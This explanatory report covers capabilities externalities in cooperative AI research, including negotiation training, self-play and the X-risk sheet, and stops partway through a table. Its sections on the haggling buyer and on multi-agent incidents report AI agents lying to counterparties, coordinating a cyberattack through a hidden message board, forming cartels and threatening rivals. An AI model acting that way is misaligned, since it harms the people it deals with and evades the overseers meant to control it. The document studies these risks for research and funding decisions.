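# Capabilities externalities in cooperative AI research: how projects are assessed and chosen

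## What a capabilities externality is and why it matters for cooperation research

A capabilities externality is an increase in the general abilities of AI systems that comes as a side effect of work to make them safer. The term comes from AI safety research, where a project can raise a safety score and also help someone build a more powerful model. It is hard to apply to cooperative AI, which looks for ways to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, because an agent that cooperates well has to model other people's wishes, plan over many turns and persuade. Those abilities are closely related to general intelligence, and some of them also help an agent exploit whoever it deals with. Researchers and the foundations that fund them therefore want to know whether a project improves safety more than it improves general abilities.

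### A buyer that learned to haggle

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to bargain over the price of ordinary retail goods. The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, and the seller ran on an untrained copy of the same model. The buyer has a private budget B, the seller has a private cost C, and neither knows the other's limit. If they settle on a price P, the buyer's reward is

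R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When the buyer's budget exceeds the seller's cost, the buyer earns a reward of 0 for paying its whole budget and 1 for pushing the price down to the seller's cost. Walking away earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward, so it trained the buyer to push the price down towards the seller's cost.

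On 128 products not used in training, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 73% to 92%. Offers above the budget fell from about 10% to 0.1%. In completed deals, the buyer's share of the bargaining room rose from 0.24 to 0.84.

There is a case for calling this safer AI, not only stronger AI. An agent that respects its owner's spending limit is more reliable, and a deal priced between cost and budget leaves both sides better off than no deal. But multiplying the published deal rate by each side's share, a calculation Liu, Chen and colleagues do not make, shows that the seller's average takings fall from roughly 56% of the available surplus to 15%, while the total that the two sides realise grows from 73% to 92%. In one transcript, the buyer had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and closed at $30 after falsely writing "I can go no higher."

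Against a stronger seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the trained buyer closed 75% of negotiations, compared with 60.5% for its untrained version. GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role closed 91% but earned less than half the trained buyer's reward. The trained buyer earned more for itself by letting more good deals fail than GPT-5.4 did.

The main text reports no test of mathematics, coding or general reasoning before and after training, so the size of any capabilities externality is unknown. Another experiment gives a reason to look for one. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model by having it play tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a simple negotiation game against copies of itself (self-play). Its average score across eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, without practice on any benchmark-style problems.

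Negotiation training may not explain all of that gain, since training on poker alone brought the same model to 43.4% and the main comparison doesn't include negotiation alone. The gain was also smaller, at 1.4 points, in a model already heavily trained in reasoning. It isn't strictly an externality either, because better reasoning was the aim. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that training on bargaining games improves only bargaining. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, was one of the project's sponsors.

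### General capabilities and their mixed effects

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) supplies the standard definitions. General capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, sequential decision making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. The paper gives the example of a researcher who wants to improve model A on a safety metric. The researcher might produce model B, which scores higher on the metric but is no more capable in general, or model C, which scores higher on the metric and is also more capable in general. The capabilities externality is the gain in general capabilities from A to C.

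Making a model more capable does not necessarily make it less safe. A more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily, but it can also do more damage or serve a malicious user better. An agent with a better picture of the world is less likely to cause unintended consequences, but it is also more capable at everything else. Planning over longer periods may make an agent more prudent about irreversible steps while also helping it achieve harder goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow an old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, under which someone can be knowledgeable, rigorous and quick-witted without being honest or kind. The effect of added capability on safety is therefore uncertain, and a safety researcher who produces it cannot simply count it as a gain or a loss. The researcher can aim to improve safety by more than ordinary progress would have improved it anyway.

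Their treatment of truthfulness suggests how to do this. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so someone who wants a clear safety gain does better to work on calibration and honesty. The haggling buyer's behavior can be split up in the same way, though neither paper does so. Keeping to the budget is near the safety end, while taking surplus from the seller is near the power end. Honesty about one's limits, which the reward did nothing to encourage, would be a separate safety goal.

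### Differential progress, from 2002 to 2022

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and named this differential technological development. For example, vaccines and sensors would come before biological weapons. Bostrom argued that with many independent powers and limited surveillance, nobody can fully enforce a ban on a commercially attractive technology, and a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a self-replicating weapon. But people do have some influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. On this account, a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral, unless a responsible country makes it.

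Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the things to develop sooner. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other risks. Twenty years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the same essay when they ask safety researchers to improve safety "differentially" and to avoid raising general capability. So people can accept the principle and still disagree about whether to advance general intelligence.

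In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) addressed the idea to governments, research funders and companies. They wrote in a forum post, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, that discussion had until then stayed within a limited community. They use climate policy as a model, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm from older ones by replacing them. They ask decision makers to look across a whole portfolio of technologies and to advance defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes early.

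The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. In the 2022 working paper they call the approach a "principle" of responsible innovation, but in the 2023 revision they present it more modestly, as one lens among others, and say its suggestions then need broader scrutiny.

The wider term, differential progress, covers abilities as well as whole technologies. It means progress on beneficial or protective abilities relative to progress on risky ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation applies a version of this idea to cooperative skills.

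### Cooperative AI and mixed motives

Allan Dafoe, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, had earlier led the paper that gave cooperative AI its name. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, define the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They list four things that cooperation draws on:

- understanding of other agents' beliefs, incentives and abilities;
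- communication, including ways past mistrust and deception;
- commitment, so that a party that would gain by breaking a promise still keeps it;
- institutions, from informal norms to legal systems.

The scope for cooperation depends on how much the parties' interests overlap. In a game of pure common interest, whatever helps one player helps the others, while in a game of pure conflict, one player's gain is the other's loss, so cooperation is impossible. Mixed-motive games fall between these extremes. The players' interests partly agree and partly clash, so trust, deception and broken promises become problems. Dafoe and colleagues complain that machine learning has focused too much on games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go, although pure conflict is rare in life.

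Haggling over a price is only barely a mixed-motive setting, because both sides want a deal but, once a deal is certain, every dollar is contested. Bargaining over several issues leaves more room for cooperation. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers on contracts with seven to ten terms, where each side can give way on terms it cares little about in return for terms it cares about more. Skill in this setting means increasing the deal's total value as well as claiming a share of it. But the reward depends only on the seller's own result, so it encourages a larger total only where the seller gets some of the gain. The games in *SPIRAL*, including the negotiation game, are all zero-sum, so they have no cooperative element.

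*Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, separates cooperative capabilities (what a system can do) from cooperative propensities (what it tends to do). For example, an agent in any of these settings may be able to find a fair compromise but never look for one.

The haggling buyer shows how training can change both propensity and capability. Before training, it opened one negotiation by offering $50 of its $56 budget. After training, it offered $10 in the same negotiation. Any language model can type a smaller number, so this looks like a change in propensity. But early in training, when the buyer had learned little beyond opening very low, sellers walked away and the deal rate fell. Later, the buyer learned to keep sellers talking, and it closed around 90% of deals while still opening low. That looks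 more like a new capability, although Liu, Chen and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate the two.

### Two side effects that need separate tests

Critics of a cooperation project may have either of two worries, both often called "externalities". One is that the project speeds up general AI progress. The other is that it produces a dual-use skill, which can be used for cooperation but also for deception, coercion or disempowering others.

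Research can make agents better at coercion without improving their general capabilities, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a reliable way for an agent to bind itself to a future action would not raise its mathematics score, but it would let the agent make credible threats as well as credible promises, an overlap that Dafoe and colleagues point out. A training method, on the other hand, might improve reasoning in general without giving any particular advantage in manipulation. General progress affects everyone through the pace of the whole field, while a coercive skill harms the party it is used against. When agents use better cooperation against people outside their group, as sellers do when they fix prices, the harm is a collusion externality.

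Separating the two in data takes some care. *SPIRAL* trained one specialist model each on tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation, then tested them on an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the negotiation specialist won 82.8% of its games, the poker specialist 81.6% and the tic-tac-toe specialist 79.9%, compared with 49.6% for the untrained model. Most of the improvement came from practice at any of the three games, which points to a general gain. Negotiation practice may have added a small gain of its own, since the negotiation specialist also came out ahead when the specialists played each other, winning 55.8% of its games. Without the Gemini results, that lead could be mistaken for evidence that negotiation practice teaches deceit.

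### Benchmarks, tried methods and proposals

The available evidence also depends on what someone is assessing.

| Object | Question | Evidence that exists |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark | Does a higher score mean anything beyond greater general capability? | Scores of many existing models on this benchmark and on general ones |
| A method someone has tried | Did it improve safety by more than it improved general capability? | Results for the same model before and after |
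| A proposal not yet carried out | Is it likely to do so? | Written argument, results of similar methods, estimates of what others would do anyway |

A benchmark whose scores simply rise with general capability makes it easy to present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which is called safetywashing. A method tested on such a benchmark may still improve safety without adding much general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example from anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without substantially improving accuracy.

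Assessing a method that has been tried requires at least two measurements, one of the safety goal and one of general capability. Liu, Chen and colleagues provide detailed bargaining results but no measure of general capability. Bargaining gains can also be narrow. In Tabacof and Joglekar's experiments, one of the smallest seller models improved on average after training at a high learning rate, but mostly against the test buyer from the same model family as the training buyers. Such a gain may reflect familiarity with one kind of opponent, in which case it is not evidence of either safety or general capability.

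A proposal has no scores. The X-risk sheet, a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote for authors of safety papers, is one way to write down the reasoning so that others can challenge it.

### Agents for sale, agents in teams

For years most of this research concerned laboratory games, but that has changed. Tabacof and Joglekar, of the company research group Fin AI Research, want small models that can sell cheaply at scale. One of their seller models matched two frontier models and fits on a single 48-gigabyte processor. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade on behalf of 69 employees for a week, as it describes in *Project Deal*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice they were losing out.

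Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million in grants from the company and its partners. The company expects millions of agents from different organisations to negotiate and transact with one another soon, and says that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation.

Training for teamwork appears to have had side effects already. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), reviews a case in which OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that training its models to work as subordinates in a team helped cause them to defer to one another. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these tests, and outside investigations were still running when Anderson wrote in August.

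After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest. Anthropic blamed the combination of that training and some business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared in a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was trained without either.

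## The questionnaire: judging a project in writing

Before anyone runs an experiment, a reviewer can only assess the argument for running it. The X-risk sheet by Hendrycks and Mazeika is a standard form for that argument. It is for authors who believe their research reduces existential risks (x-risks) from AI, which are risks that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Authors fill in the sheet themselves and append it to their paper.

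The first eight of the questionnaire's 15 items concern the work's effect on the safety of future systems. Items 9 to 14 concern the balance between safety and general capabilities, and item 15 is a space for doubts and explanations.

### Items 9 to 14

Authors answer items 9 and 10 in prose. Items 11 to 14 are checkboxes, and a tick counts against the project.

| Item | What authors have to consider | Purpose |
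|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How the work improves safety more than general capabilities | To set out the overall case, ideally with likely objections and what would change the authors' minds |
| 10. Red teaming | One way the work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer | To make authors look for drawbacks in their own work |
| 11. General tasks | Whether it advances tasks that capabilities researchers already work on | To detect a clear capabilities externality |
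| 12. General goals | Whether it helps research towards any of 19 listed goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency and sequential decision making, or similar ones | To detect a clear externality in broad abilities |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Whether cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people | To detect skills that come with general intelligence |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Whether safety improves along with, or because of, other capabilities | To detect a relatively large externality |

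The simplest good answer to item 9 is that the work improves safety without appreciably improving general capabilities. Item 14 depends on Hendrycks and Mazeika's view that safety researchers don't have to build stronger systems first in order to study them. They think safety researchers have enough to do already and can use stronger systems once the rest of the field has built them.

The form opens with a warning that no individual answer is decisive. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika tick item 13 in their sheet for Outlier Exposure, a method for detecting anomalies, and still conclude that the method improves the balance. But they give the items no weights and set no threshold, so a reader who sees three ticks beside a persuasive overview has to decide how much the ticks should count against it.

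### Adversarial training and Jiminy Cricket

Outlier Exposure is one of five published papers for which Hendrycks and Mazeika completed a sheet. Another introduced a form of adversarial training, in which a neural network learns from inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. The network then makes fewer mistakes on such inputs, but it is less accurate on ordinary ones and takes considerably more computation to train.

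The lost accuracy helps the method on item 9, because safety rises while general capability falls. On item 8, which covers competitive pressures, the same loss counts against the method, which gets a tick because companies may not want a safety feature that makes their products worse. A method that left general capability unchanged would do well on both items.

In discussing red teaming, Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that other researchers improved language models with adversarial training. They still leave items 11 and 12 empty because they consider this a one-off gain with little further potential, and because it was not part of the paper they were assessing. The second reason is generous to authors, since spillover often happens when other people put a method to a new use, and such uses would never count.

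The other example is Jiminy Cricket, a suite of 25 text adventure games that Hendrycks and Mazeika had helped create. People labelled the morality of actions in each game, so researchers can measure how morally an agent behaves as well as how far it gets. The overview argues that the games largely overlap with an existing collection, so they add a way to measure morality but little for anyone who only wants agents that play better.

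To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, the Jiminy Cricket team modified Hugging Face Transformers, a software library, to generate text with the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika write in this sheet that the change "contributes to general capabilities research." Item 12 lists efficiency, but they leave the box unchecked, explaining that other tools already offered similar speed-ups and that the marginal impact was low.

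The explanation is reasonable, but item 12 as worded does not exempt small contributions. Its list also includes sequential decision making, and playing a text adventure is a clear case of that. Hendrycks and Mazeika seem to tick the box only when a paper contributes substantially to a listed ability, not whenever its subject involves one.

Items 11 to 14 give 20 boxes across the five sheets, and the only tick is on the sheet for Outlier Exposure. This is not surprising, because Hendrycks and Mazeika chose these papers as examples of work that reduces risk. But the sheets give authors no example of a project that fails, and none of the five papers is about cooperation.

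### Two questions and a verdict on cooperative AI

For cooperation, the closest thing to a published assessment is in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts from 2022 that judges whole research areas. In the fifth post, Hendrycks and a co-author ask two questions about each area:

- How much would progress in general capabilities help with this problem?
- How much would progress on this problem help general capabilities?

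If general progress helps a lot with a problem, the problem may shrink without special effort. Work on the problem has a large externality if it helps general progress a lot. An area can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other.

Power-averseness means discouraging models from gaining more power than they need. Hendrycks and his co-author expect general progress to make power-seeking worse, because it becomes a more workable strategy as models become more capable. Work on power-averseness would, if anything, reduce general capabilities by restricting a model's options. Moral decision-making, by contrast, benefits from general progress, because a model that understands the world better can better predict the consequences of its actions. They think work on moral decision-making can avoid advancing general capabilities if researchers model lasting human values rather than users'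 preferences among films or summaries, since users prefer smarter models.

For cooperative AI, their answer to the first question is that general progress may not solve the problem. Agents that plan very far ahead may have more reason to cooperate, but cooperation among humans was hard to achieve and is hard to enforce, and powerful people often prefer to dominate.

Their answer to the second question depends on the method. Training agents to play games better would also make them better at cooperative games, but Hendrycks and his co-author consider this naive. They would instead make models intrinsically disposed to cooperate, for example by helping strangers, returning help and caring whether others achieve their goals. They write that spillover "should be easier to avoid" with this approach. They add that researchers should avoid methods that also help agents collude.

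They then rate the area on a scale of one to three dots:

| Criterion | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 3 of 3 | Of the areas that use AI to make society safer, it is the most targeted at existential risk from AI |
| Neglectedness | 3 of 3 | Few researchers work on it |
| Tractability | 1 of 3 | Meaningful research on decisions by several agents over time is currently especially difficult |

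The first two ratings favour the area, but the last means extra effort would probably bring little progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the same ratings in their paper. Of the 12 problems in their table, only transparency and value clarification (building AI that can do moral philosophy) share the lowest score for tractability.

A reader disputed the neglectedness rating in a comment under the post, citing a paper's count of nearly 10,000 works on multi-agent reinforcement learning in Google Scholar for 2020. The rating holds only if cooperative AI is defined much more narrowly than multi-agent learning. That definition is defensible, because an agent can learn to beat others without learning to cooperate with them, but a funder who used the broader one would rate the field as less neglected.

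The tractability rating is out of date. Researchers can now start from language models that already converse and plan, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did when they trained their haggling buyer. Their work also supports the advice behind item 14, because they studied bargaining without first building a more capable model.

### Are dispositions really the safer route?

The post asserts in one sentence, without an experiment or a citation, that dispositions should spill over less. The reasoning gains in *SPIRAL* have since lent some support to its claim about games, although the games in *SPIRAL* are zero-sum and do not test cooperative play.

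Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a distinction between moral and intellectual virtues that suggests an argument for the claim about dispositions: it should be possible to make an agent kinder without making it more quick-witted. But helping takes skill, because the agent has to work out what the other party wants and how to bring it about. If the training reward depends on whether the help succeeds, it encourages the agent to improve at both, and the supposedly safer route begins to resemble the naive one.

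The claim is more plausible for training that changes only which option an agent chooses among those it already understands. For example, an agent that can already identify a fair split could learn to propose it more often. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest artificial reputation systems, which might work by changing what agents know about each other without training them further. They give no measurement of spillover for either suggestion.

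### Does intelligence predict cooperation?

Item 13 is based on the idea that if general cognitive ability strongly predicts a skill in humans, the skill may be hard to improve in machines without improving general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not answer the item for cooperation, but economists have collected relevant evidence.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), gave participants a test of abstract reasoning. They then put high scorers and low scorers into separate groups to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs, in experimental units, were:

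| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 each | 12 for the player, 50 for the partner |
| Player defects | 50 for the player, 12 for the partner | 25 each |

After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gained 2 units at once but could cost far more later. Suppose that the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects ever after. A player who always cooperates can then expect

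48 / (1 − 0.75) = 192

units, while a player who always defects can expect

50 + (0.75 × 25) / (1 − 0.75) = 125.

Both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation. As they gained experience, the high-scoring groups approached full cooperation, while cooperation declined in the low-scoring groups. The gap came from small but persistent differences in how players responded to a partner's cooperation. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round, the gap disappeared. This suggests that the high scorers cooperated more when future rounds made it worthwhile, and were not simply nicer.

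The same researchers also grouped people by two personality traits, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Both affected cooperation, but only temporarily. Agreeableness is probably the closest human equivalent of a cooperative disposition, so this result is some evidence against the route that Hendrycks and his co-author prefer. In this game, a friendly disposition had a less lasting effect than the ability to see one's long-term interest. However, developers may be able to give a model a much stronger and steadier disposition than people have.

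A wider but cruder comparison supports the same conclusion. Garett Jones, in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008), compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at different American universities. Students cooperated about 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. But universities differ in many other respects, and the effect is modest given that the questionnaire item concerns skills "highly predicted" by general ability.

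On this evidence, the answer to item 13 varies across cooperative AI projects. Researchers who train agents to sustain cooperation in repeated games should probably tick it. The case for ticking it is much weaker for researchers who want agents to help strangers they will never meet again, because the high scorers' advantage depended on the prospect of future rounds.

A pattern in people also need not hold for models, and researchers can now examine models directly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on eight AI benchmarks correlate positively in all 28 possible pairs, with an average correlation of 0.82. Models therefore have something like general aptitude, though it reflects reasoning on knowledge-heavy problems much more than programming. Researchers can also compare models' tendencies with their capability. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) relates measures such as the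 strength and coherence of models' preferences to a general capability index across 20 models. Of 15 correlations, 14 kept the same sign when the researchers replaced the index with any of six alternatives. Researchers could analyze models' cooperative choices in the same way.

### How authors have used the sheet

At least seven papers published between June 2022 and March 2024 include a completed copy of the sheet, and Hendrycks co-authored four of them. The answers differ so much in frankness and detail that they show the form's weaknesses better than the original examples do.

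The most candid answers to the questionnaire are in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on training AI with feedback from people with different areas of expertise. The hope stated in item 9 is to make reinforcement learning from human feedback more capable, so that it works better on tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research. In its red-teaming answer, the paper concedes that better models of human preferences may improve the most advanced systems and so hasten existential risk.

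The overview in *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal states, is one sentence: "This work mainly improves transparency and control." It does not address general capabilities. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) gives a long answer, arguing that the framework encourages people to consider safety before improving capabilities, and that states with bad intentions already understand how to use such thinking. It is hard to say what evidence could count against this argument.

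*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) states that its authors deliberately removed every idea for improving AI capabilities from the paper. This concrete precaution shows how considering spillover can affect what researchers publish, but readers cannot check it because they cannot see what was removed.

Two later sheets reach favourable conclusions on different grounds. *HarmBench* (2024) is a benchmark for automated attempts to make language models misbehave. It accepts that such tools could make AI more reliable and so strengthen the economic case for giving it more autonomy, but considers this "currently outweighed" by the reduction in malicious use. It estimates neither effect. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) measures hazardous knowledge in models and includes a method for removing it, known as unlearning. It argues that unlearning removes specific capabilities and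 does not improve general ones. This argument is stronger because it follows from what the method does.

### Self-grading and a box that fits almost everything

Authors grade their own work, and they usually want to continue it. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, an online project proposal, warns that safety researchers may be relaxed about their effect on capabilities because of motivated reasoning, or because of groupthink in which nobody worries because nobody else does. The questionnaire's red-teaming item is meant to counter this, but Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves answered it "N/A" in their sheet for a theoretical paper on power-seeking.

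The wording of the red-teaming item also lets authors avoid discussing capabilities. They may describe how their work hastens either general capabilities or existential risks, and the second can be easier to admit. *Representation Engineering* answers that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI. *The WMDP Benchmark* answers that the benchmark might guide malicious users. These are real concerns, but neither answer identifies a way the research could make models more capable. Splitting the item into two questions would require authors to address capabilities directly.

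The general-goals item is the least useful for cooperation research because it would not distinguish a project that trains agents to extract better prices from one that trains them to keep promises. Most multi-agent projects involve agents that act in turn and plan around one another, so authors who read the item literally would tick the box for nearly all of them. If authors instead followed the example of Jiminy Cricket, the teams behind both projects could argue that they add little to planning as such and leave the box empty. The item would work better if authors had to name the listed abilities that their method trains and say why each should or should not improve.

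Answers from different projects cannot be compared. *The Expertise Problem* expects some spillover and *HarmBench* says its own is outweighed, but neither sheet estimates the amount. A funder who preferred the sheet with fewer admissions would reward authors for saying less. The sheet is more useful alongside the measurements of safety and capability that Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend.

Some cooperation researchers have written about side effects without using the form. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) presents a benchmark based on a variant of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for investing in their people's welfare as well as for conquest. The paper expresses the hope that the benchmark will speed up progress in cooperative capabilities, as earlier benchmarks did for general capabilities. In a free-form statement on societal impact, it acknowledges that such work may have harmful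 side effects and that nobody yet knows how to give AI systems cooperative capabilities while preventing them from colluding against human overseers. The statement covers a danger that items 11 to 14 leave out. But a free-form statement doesn't require authors to explain why safety should improve more than general capability, which is the purpose of item 9.

No standard questionnaire has clearly replaced the sheet. Hendrycks and Mazeika later helped develop a statistical counterpart to item 13. This test uses the scores of many models to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability.

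## Measuring one method's effect on safety and on capability

Once researchers have trained a model with a new method, they can replace part of the written argument with scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest using the method's own safety metric and a measure that tracks general capability, such as reward in Atari video games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In this report, ΔS is the safety score after the method minus the score before it, and ΔC is the same difference for the capability score.

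Even when ΔS is positive, the safety score might have risen as much without the method, as models became more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with a plot of the image classifiers mentioned earlier, in which accuracy and anomaly detection rise together in a band. One method improves both scores by moving a model further along the band, so the model detects anomalies only about as well as other classifiers of the same accuracy. Other methods lift a model above the band. Researchers should therefore compare the new model with an ordinary model of the same capability, as well as with the model they started from.

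### Why the ratio fails as a number

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe their aim as improving "a safety-capabilities ratio", but they qualify the phrase with "so to speak", and their practical advice involves no division. A literal ratio of ΔS to ΔC would depend on the units used. A method that adds 3 points of anomaly detection and 4 percentage points of accuracy has a ratio of 0.75, or 75 if accuracy is recorded as a fraction between 0 and 1.

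The ratio is also undefined when a method improves safety and leaves capability unchanged, because ΔC is zero, even though this is where the ratio should be highest. A negative ratio doesn't show whether safety or capability improved. For example, a method that raises safety by 2 and lowers capability by 1 has a ratio of −2, and so does a method that lowers safety by 2 and raises capability by 1.

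### Distance from the trend line

Subtraction avoids these problems. The measure that follows is a construction offered here, and none of the papers in this section uses it. Suppose that, among ordinary models, the safety score rises by b points for each point of capability. A method's distance from the trend is then

D = ΔS − b × ΔC

With b = 0.5, two imaginary methods compare as follows.

| Method | ΔC | ΔS | Rise expected by default | Distance from the trend | Ratio ΔS/ΔC |
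|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +4 | +3 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 | undefined |

Method X has the larger safety gain, but two of its three points would be expected from ordinary progress. Method Y exceeds the trend by more. Rescaling the capability score rescales b inversely, so D stays the same. D is in units of the safety score, so comparing methods with different safety metrics requires a common scale, such as the typical scatter of ordinary models around the line.

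The result for X depends heavily on the slope. If b is really 0.75, X's advantage disappears, while Y's remains 2 whatever the slope. The ratio ΔS/ΔC is modestly useful here because, when ΔC is positive, it equals the slope at which a method stops beating the trend.

D does not show how much capability a method adds. A method with a ΔC of 20 and a ΔS of 12 has a D of 2, the same as Y. Researchers should therefore report ΔC alongside D. How much the capability spillover matters is a separate judgement.

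Estimating b requires scores from many ordinary models, and for cooperation it is uncertain even whether b is positive or negative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in public goods games, where each player is tempted to let the others pay for a shared benefit. Traditional language models cooperated about as well as people do, while models built for reasoning often failed to sustain cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when comparing the same model with and without reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 100% of its moves in a trust game when it answered directly and in 6.9% when it reasoned first.

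If the slope b is negative, a method that adds capability can have a positive D even if cooperation doesn't change. With b = −0.5, a method that adds four points of capability and leaves cooperation unchanged has a D of 2. Some of that score is fair, since cooperation would otherwise have fallen, but the method still has a spillover.

### Self-play on competitive games

Many multi-agent papers measure only one of the two effects. *SPIRAL*, the self-play experiment described earlier, measures ΔC in detail, but its main text has no safety metric. The models in the table below trained on all three of its zero-sum games. Six of the eight benchmarks consist of mathematics problems. The others are GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

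| Model | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

The large gains are all in base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The two models that had already received further training gained 2 points or less. Perhaps the games mostly taught habits that a developer's usual training would have taught anyway. If so, the smaller figures better indicate what self-play would add to a finished product, though two models are weak evidence.

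Practice at games may help with mathematics because some habits of reasoning carry over. *SPIRAL* used a language model to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

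The way a model learns a game also affects ΔC. When the same team trained models to imitate 25,000 expert games, Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 39.7 and the DeepSeek model fell from 60.4 to 58.3. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025) also used imitation in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, with up to a million recorded decisions for each of eight card games. The models became strong players but lost general ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Mixing general instruction data into the training reduced the loss. A negative ΔC may therefore be specific to one training recipe, and another team using the same idea may be able to avoid it.

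### When the training game is cooperative

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of cooperative training more directly. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players share one score and give each other hints. Training on Hanabi raised the model's average on seven benchmarks from 60.7 to 62.1, compared with 61.4 after poker and 63.5 after tic-tac-toe, so the cooperative game had no unusual effect on general reasoning.

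The evidence for the Hanabi gain is also weak. The score on AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, rose by 6.6 points, or two problems. Scores fell by 5 points on AMC, another mathematics competition, and by 3 on GPQA-Diamond. Nearly all of the average gain comes from AQUA, a set of algebra word problems, where the score rose from 39.8% to 48.0%. But the untrained model scored 80.7% on AQUA when it worked in a system of debating agents, so its low score when working alone may reflect unfinished or badly formatted answers more than weak algebra.

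Yuan and colleagues also tested the models in AutoGen, a framework in which several agents solve a problem together. Hanabi practice raised the average from 79.1 to 81.5, nearly twice the gain when the model worked alone. They attribute this to training in cooperation, but the model trained on poker also averaged 81.5.

None of these scores clearly measures ΔS. Hanabi is a game of pure common interest, so a better score shows cooperative capability but not how the agent would behave when interests conflict.

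### Three studies with both measurements

Three studies from 2026 trained models for cooperation or negotiation and reported general benchmarks as well.

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a team version of the prisoner's dilemma in which five teammates discuss each move and then vote. It trained Qwen3-14B to imitate a larger model's persuasive arguments for cooperating. *The Memory Curse* trained Mistral-7B on reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds of a public goods game, then tested it on four games while showing it the previous 80 rounds. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-14B negotiate moral dilemmas with a copy of itself that held an opposing view, and another language model scored the outcome.

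| Training | Change in cooperation or negotiation | Change in general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
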